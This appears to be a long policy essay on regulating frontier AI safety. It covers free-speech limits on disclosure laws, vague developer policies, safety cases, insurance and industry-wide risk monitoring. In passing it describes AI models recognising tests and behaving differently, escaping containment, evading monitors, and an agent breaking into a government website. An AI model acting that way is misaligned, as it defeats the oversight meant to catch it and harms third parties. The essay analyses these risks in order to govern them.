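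An AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes medicines a poor comparison, because a pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a patient's home. Finance is closer. Some banks reduce their borrowing just before the date on which they report it, and regulators can respond by asking for daily averages. The car industry is closer still. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. European regulators later added tests on the road. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software deliberately, so there were people to question and documents to find, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

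### Does respect for speech favour procedure?

Platform law leaves many decisions to companies partly out of respect for free speech, since a government that decided which lawful opinions could stay online would be a censor. The DSA therefore creates no new liability for content, according to Terzis and colleagues, and deals with the processes platforms use to promote and remove it. British ministers proposed rules on content that was legal but harmful to adults, but dropped them after political opposition.

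The objection to censorship is a much weaker reason to regulate procedure when the subject is hazardous technology. A law requiring strong encryption for model weights would not favour any opinion, nor would one requiring filters to stop nearly all requests for help making nerve agents. Legislators may still prefer to regulate procedure because the science is uncertain and companies know more than officials. But unlike the objection to censorship, those reasons weaken as regulators learn more.

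Some AI rules come close to regulating speech. One of the four risks in the EU's Code is harmful manipulation, and an official who decided which persuasive answers were harmful might end up judging political arguments. A very broad filter on biology could also keep lawful information from students. Platform law's caution about regulating speech is useful in these cases. For the theft of a model or its escape from a test, nuclear power and medicines are better comparisons, because governments set minimum standards for both without deciding what anyone may say.

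### Compelled reports and the First Amendment

In the United States, respect for speech can also limit transparency duties, because the First Amendment protects people and companies from having to speak as well as from having to stay silent. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts use to judge laws of this kind:

| Standard | When it applies | What the state must show |
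|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive. |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. |
| Zauderer review, named after a 1985 case | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive. |

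The choice of standard often decides the case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the owner of the platform X challenged a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the Attorney General twice a year. In these reports, companies had to disclose whether and how they defined six kinds of content, such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and how many posts of each kind they had acted against. A company that left out or misrepresented this information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

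A trial judge applied the most lenient standard and refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in September 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) reasoned for the court that the reports were not commercial speech because they would make companies reveal their opinions on intensely disputed subjects. California argued that the law was only a transparency measure and did not force any company to adopt a definition. Smith replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" He applied strict scrutiny and found the law broader than necessary because, for example, a company could tell consumers whether it moderated a category without having to define it.

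The judgment did not settle whether a state may require a company to post its terms or describe how it enforces them. Law professor Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, thinks that even the duty to post terms has serious constitutional defects. A further judgment in February 2025, quoted by the campaigning website MRC Free Speech America (2025), declared the provisions on the six categories unconstitutional.

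*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the month before *X Corp.*, is closer to AI safety because it concerned risk assessments. The Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that platforms write reports on how their designs might expose children to harmful but lawful content. The court objected, as quoted by the think tank AEI, that the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". This objection would carry less weight against SB 53, because assessing whether a model could help build a weapon does not require a developer to censor lawful opinions.

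### Climate reports and training data

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws about climate change. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that opponents had complained of massive costs as well as forced speech. The court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked the requirements to report emissions by suppliers and customers and the financial risks of climate change.

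The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the court treated emissions disclosures and climate-risk reports differently. The court treated disclosures of a company's own past emissions as commercial speech because they contain facts that investors can use. A climate-risk report requires predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputations, and judgments about how a company should respond to a politically contested problem. So the court applied strict scrutiny to the reporting requirement and found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

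The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so it did not settle the case, and the judges split two to one. Judge Bennett, who had also heard *X Corp.*, would have blocked the emissions reports too, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). He did not think information becomes commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

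A case about AI is now before the same court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary of the datasets" behind their systems (quoted in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it, because the summaries help the public compare products and so are probably commercial speech. But he applied the intermediate standard, not the most lenient one, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

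The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California and argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November. They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

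### What the rulings could mean for safety policies

None of these cases concerns SB 53, but they suggest that its duties are not equally secure:

| Duty in SB 53 | Closest ruling | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Publish facts about a new model's assessment, such as how far outsiders took part | A company's own emissions: allowed for now | Fairly good |
| Publish a safety policy | Posting terms of service: left open in *X Corp.* | Uncertain |
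| Assess catastrophic risks and report the conclusions | Climate-risk reports: blocked | More doubtful |
| Follow the published policy | None of these cases | Better, because the duty mainly concerns conduct |

A developer that challenged the third duty could argue that estimates of catastrophic risk are predictions on a disputed subject. The dispute would not have to be political. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. California could reply that a developer remains free to report that its risks are small, but Smith gave little weight to a similar argument in *X Corp.*

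The state would have better replies. Preventing mass deaths is a more urgent aim than informing investors. The climate court also objected that companies would have to estimate their suppliers' emissions from poor data, whereas a developer has its own test results. Encouraging voluntary disclosure is less restrictive, but several signatories of the voluntary Seoul commitments did not publish a policy.

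Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to connect the facts to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A safety law that followed this advice would be easier to defend, but the disclosures it required would be less informative. A list of tests and scores is factual, but the most useful part of a risk report is a judgment, namely the developer's argument that the scores show the model is safe enough to release.

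Drug regulation may offer a way to keep that argument. A drug maker submits its trial results and its case for the drug's safety when it applies for permission to sell the drug, so the report is part of a decision about a product. The climate ruling also lends support, because it treats direct regulation of emissions as less restrictive than compelled reports about climate risk. Even if a state could not force a developer to publish its opinion of catastrophic risk, it might still be able to require the developer to secure its model weights.

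## What could stop developers from writing weak policies or weakening them later?

A law that punishes a developer for breaking its own safety policy, such as California's SB 53, gives the developer a reason to promise less. According to Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a developer can comply with SB 53 if it will "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The state could therefore fine a developer that fell short of a strict plan, but not one that took fewer precautions and had promised almost nothing.

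### One safeguard written in two ways

Suppose a developer wants to stop people from using its model to make a pathogen. It could write the safeguard as a precise duty:

> Before we release a model that has reached our biological threshold, an outside team will send it 2,000 disguised requests for help making a pathogen. We will not release the model if it answers more than 1% of them.

Or it could write a discretionary aim:

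> Before we release a model that may pose biological risks, we will consider appropriate safeguards and aim to reduce those risks to a level we judge acceptable.

The table shows what an enforcer could prove under each of these invented clauses.

| What happened | Precise duty | Discretionary aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | Breach: there is no test record | No breach if managers considered other safeguards |
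| The model answered 60 requests (3%) and the developer released it | Breach: the limit was 20 | No breach if managers judged the risk acceptable |
| The model answered 10 requests, but the team had chosen easy ones | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| The model passed, but managers released it without discussing an engineer's warning about a new way around the filters | No breach | Possible breach: they did not consider the new risk |

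In the case of the 60 answers, the enforcer can prove a breach of the precise clause with a test log and a release date. To prove a breach of the broad aim, the enforcer would need emails or testimony showing that managers did not believe their own judgment. But broad wording can cover a danger nobody foresaw, as the last row shows.

Larger fines make vague wording more attractive. Suppose the developer misses the 1% limit in one release out of ten, and the state could prove a breach in half of those cases under the precise clause but in only 2% under the aim. With a fine of $1 million, the precise clause costs the developer an average of $50,000 per release and the aim costs $2,000. That $48,000 difference would hardly matter to a large company, but with a fine of $600 million it would be $28.8 million. California's legislature reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million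 while considering the bill, according to an Assembly committee analysis. This weakened both the deterrent against breaches and the incentive to write vaguely.

There is little direct evidence that developers have responded to SB 53 in this way. xAI replaced "would" with "may" before the law existed, so companies have other reasons to loosen their wording. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate documents for regulators. This could limit their legal risk, but they may just have wanted documents that matched the new requirements.

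### Who would decide instead

Lawmakers have several ways to make a policy stricter or harder to weaken. They differ mainly in who decides how much safety is enough.

| Remedy | Who decides | What they need to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards in law | Legislature or agency, for all developers | Which precautions work across the industry | The standard is wrong or outdated |
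| Prior approval of each policy | Agency, one developer at a time | Whether the policy would control the developer's risks | Officials approve a weak text they do not understand |
| Limits on weakening amendments | Developer at first, then an agency | Whether a change makes the policy weaker | Developers start with weak policies |
| Compulsory self-regulatory organisation | Industry body, under a public authority | How every member works | Members write rules that suit them |
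| Safety case | Whoever must accept the developer's argument | The evidence on one model or training run | A persuasive argument rests on a false assumption |
| Liability with insurance | Courts, and insurers when they set prices | What caused the harm, and how likely it was | The damage is too large for anyone to pay |

### Minimum standards

A legislature can set a minimum requirement that applies whatever a developer's policy contains, so that a developer can't avoid it by writing a vague policy. For example, it could prohibit the release of any model that answers more than 1% of a standard set of disguised harmful requests.

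The developer might still promise nothing beyond the minimum, because every stricter promise would expose it to more penalties. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by punishing breaches of the minimum heavily and breaches of stricter promises lightly, but the stricter promises would then be only weakly binding.

Australia plans to set minimum safety requirements for frontier developers alongside their published policies. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would require these developers to maintain security controls at every stage of development, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), there is no draft law yet, and the government has not specified which companies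 the rules would cover.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters in both parties, would require models to meet government safety standards and let officials limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

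### Approval, and limits on later changes

An agency could approve each developer's policy before it takes effect, as in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. An official could reject a clause about "appropriate safeguards" and ask for a number. One approval would cover many releases, but the official would have to predict how the policy would work for models that do not yet exist.

Several American proposals would instead have officials review each model. The MONITOR Act, the third proposal that Hashim and colleagues compare, would require approval before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes another bill, the American AI Security Act, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could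 release the model anyway if the agency missed its deadline. This rule would protect developers from indefinite delay, but if the agency had too few experts to finish on time, dangerous models could be released without a completed review.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, that would license AI companies as well as models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would need a public charter, renewed every ten years, and that executives would certify compliance every three months under penalty of perjury. This would make hiding a breach riskier, but an executive could truthfully certify compliance with an empty policy unless the charter set minimum terms.

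None of these approvals would by itself stop a developer from loosening its policy afterwards. SB 53, for example, makes a developer explain a change but doesn't prevent it. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company says it will update the document as its processes and the law change. A legislature could limit amendments in several ways:

- A weaker policy takes effect only after a notice period, such as 60 days.
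- A model remains subject to the policy that was in force when its training began.
- A regulator must agree to any weakening, much as the SEC must approve most of FINRA's substantive rule changes.

If a rule of the second kind had applied in February 2026, Anthropic's old pledge to pause would still have covered models already in training, but not later models.

It can be hard to tell whether an amendment weakens a policy. Suppose a policy lets a model answer at most 1% of the requests in a test, and the developer raises the limit to 2% but switches to harder requests. A model that answered 0.8% of the old requests might answer 3% of the new ones, so the new limit would be stricter for that model. The regulator would need results from both tests. If developers could never loosen a rule, they would have reason to write weak ones from the start, so the law would have to let them drop safeguards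 that they could show were useless. Neither California nor the EU has tried these limits on amendments, so there is no evidence of how developers would react.

### A regulatory body run by the industry

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic to create their own standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. The companies at first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited people familiar with the plan who said the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

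The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese article based on The Information's report, SAFA would also specify how developers should carry out their existing promises. This last task is the most relevant to vague policies, because if SAFA defined what it means to reduce a risk "sufficiently", an auditor could check whether OpenAI had done so.

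SAFA would lack two sources of FINRA's power: compulsory membership and oversight by a public authority. Meta is not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

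Congress could make membership in such a body compulsory by allowing only members to release frontier models, and it could have an agency review the body's rules and penalties. But FINRA, which regulates US brokers, has so many members that no single broker can easily write the rules to suit itself, whereas SAFA would regulate the three companies that founded it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A simplified case for a training run might look like this:

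1. **Claim.** The run will not harm anyone outside the company.
2. **Argument.** The model cannot reach the internet, and staff would stop it if it found a way.
3. **Evidence on containment.** The company's strongest existing models tried to escape from the same environment for four weeks and failed.
4. **Evidence on monitoring.** The monitoring system caught 98 of 100 staged escape attempts.
5. **Conditions.** Staff will halt the run if a model escapes or the monitor misses a real attempt.

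A reviewer can question each step. For example, the new model may be better at escaping than the models in the containment test, and real escape attempts may be harder to notice than staged ones.

Vague wording doesn't help a developer that needs a reviewer's acceptance before it can continue. Under SB 53, the state has to prove that the developer broke a promise, so any doubt about what the developer promised works in its favour. With a compulsory safety case, the developer has to prove that its model is safe enough, and a reviewer can reject an argument that is too vague to check.

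On 28 September 2026, OpenAI supported a requirement of this kind for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models behave in complex new ways at each new level of ability.

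The accompanying guidelines are fairly specific. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep uneditable records of what agents do, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. It also recommends that they track whether models recognise when they are being tested and set thresholds that block the run. The guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company.

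According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release. But it still reviews its own evidence. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz is not sure the September proposals would be enough, but thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full.

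Safety cases have failed in older industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its makers had recently completed a safety case that missed the danger. An official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the work had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date could easily make the same mistake.

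### Liability and insurance

Courts can hold a developer responsible for harm whatever its policy promised. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which might include attacks like the one on Hugging Face. A vague policy would offer little protection against such a claim. But in an ordinary negligence case, victims could use a developer's breach of a precise rule in its own policy as evidence against it, so developers would still have some incentive to write vague policies.

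If the law also required insurance, an insurer would have its own money at stake and could insist on particular precautions. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage. It would have to charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected claims. If better containment halved the chance, the insurer could charge $5 million less, which would give the developer a reason to pay for it.

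An insurer has no long record of AI accidents from which to estimate that 0.5%. It would also cap its losses. If the contract covers $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, the price reflects only 1% of the possible damage. American law addresses a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to buy insurance and to share the cost if one of them has an accident that exceeds its own cover. In return, the law limits their total liability. A similar pool for AI would give developers a financial interest in one another's safety, but the public would still bear the cost of the worst disasters.

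### When principles should become rules

Detailed rules can be wrong from the start. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it.

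Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, set out how lawmakers can choose between broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and specific rules, such as a prescribed test. Rules are easier to enforce and tell companies what to do, but they go out of date and invite box-ticking. Principles last longer and encourage companies to invent better safeguards, but are harder to enforce. The choice can differ for each requirement, and it depends on four questions:

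- How well do experts understand the risk?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is it that companies know exactly what the law requires?
- Do the companies' interests match the public's?

A legislature must also choose who writes the details. Schuett and colleagues would give the task to whoever has the expertise, can update the text quickly and has incentives that match the law's aim. The legislature can therefore let a regulator or standards body write a test, provided it can still oversee their work.

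In 2024, Schuett and colleagues favoured regulating safety policies through principles, because the science was young and companies had most of the expertise. They thought legislation could be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments. They also recommended that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and that governments urgently build expertise so the law could become more specific over time. SB 53 starts with principles but leaves out the close oversight.

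Some requirements may now be ready to become rules. OpenAI, for example, believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. The Hugging Face attack showed what can go wrong, the precaution is clear and an inspector could check it. By contrast, a statutory limit on the acceptable risk of a biological attack might be arbitrary, because experts disagree about how to measure that risk. A regulator could start with a principle and require each developer to justify its own limit, then set a common one once the evidence allowed.

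Rules can become less specific as an industry matures. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and seemed too burdensome. But those regulators started with more expertise than the industry, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, whereas AI regulators have less than AI developers.

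### Risks that no single policy covers

Even a strict policy covers only one company. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance per year that its models escape from a test environment. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is almost zero. If instead all ten use the same containment software, and the 1% is the chance that someone finds a flaw in it, the chance that all ten fail together is also 1%. Each developer could honestly report the same 1% risk in both cases.

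Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators paid too little attention to this kind of shared risk. Afterwards they added "macro-prudential" rules, which address dangers to the whole financial system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar approach for the models that developers use internally.

The first part of the proposal is a warning system. Developers, researchers and government evaluators report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator looks for patterns across companies and alerts a group of specialists, who have already agreed how to respond. If one developer found a way around its containment software, the others could fix theirs before it was bypassed too.

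The second part uses three scores to decide how many safeguards a model needs. One estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is C × A × R, where C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R range from 0 to 1. A model with C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.05 scores 4. If the company connects the model to most of its internal tools and R rises to 0.5, the score rises to 40, although the model itself has not changed.

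The second score counts the hours testers spend attacking the model and gives more weight to independent testers with better access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Models with high ECAR or inconsistent behaviour need stronger safeguards, such as tighter isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits. The requirements also become stricter for everyone when abilities grow quickly across the industry, much as banks may have to hold more capital during a lending boom.

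Mehta presents the plan as a voluntary pilot that could later become law, and acknowledges that the two American agencies involved have no power to compel reports or enforce the requirements. The weights in the formulas are placeholders. The autonomy score, A, is measured relative to the most autonomous system so far, so it would not change if every model became twice as autonomous. The third score relies on tests that a model might recognise as tests. But the warning system does not depend on these formulas, and a government could try it first.

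### Who gains and who loses from stricter duties

Established developers may benefit from strict rules because they can afford to comply. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer at SB 53's threshold of $500 million, but only 0.05% for one with $20 billion. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson raised a similar concern when Anthropic's chief executive requested an antitrust exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Ferguson warned that seeking exemptions while lobbying for new rules could look like "moat digging". 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA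 would shut out open-source developers.

This is evidence about motives more than effects, since a rule can help OpenAI's business and still make the public safer. Lawmakers can limit the harm to competition by exempting small developers from most duties, as SB 53 does, or by tying duties to a model's abilities. But a new company with a very dangerous model would still need strong safeguards, even if they were expensive.

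Regulators' lack of expertise is a stronger objection to prior approval. Industry insiders doubt that the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the skills and money to examine frontier models properly, according to ETV Bharat. The insiders may have other reasons for favouring an industry body, but the Boeing case shows how an agency can approve something its staff do not understand. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the bill for NSA reviews, argues that outside testing organisations also lack the capacity and the security clearances. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If they are right, a shortage of experts is a reason to start with approval or safety cases and hire more staff, rather than start with a long rulebook.

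Strict duties could also make developers less candid, because a company that publishes a detailed account of its weaknesses gives prosecutors and victims' lawyers evidence to use against it. SB 53's good-faith exception offers some protection. The evidence that developers become less candid is mixed. OpenAI published its detailed training guidelines while under investigation in California, but the state complains that the company was much less open in answering subpoenas.

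A legislature can protect honest reports without excusing the conduct they describe. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty, although investigators may still act on what they learn from other sources. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website, an official review recommended that Australia consider protecting companies that report incidents and near misses. The government accepted the recommendation, but its plan for a new law does not yet limit how officials could use the information that companies disclose, according to the law firm Piper Alderman.
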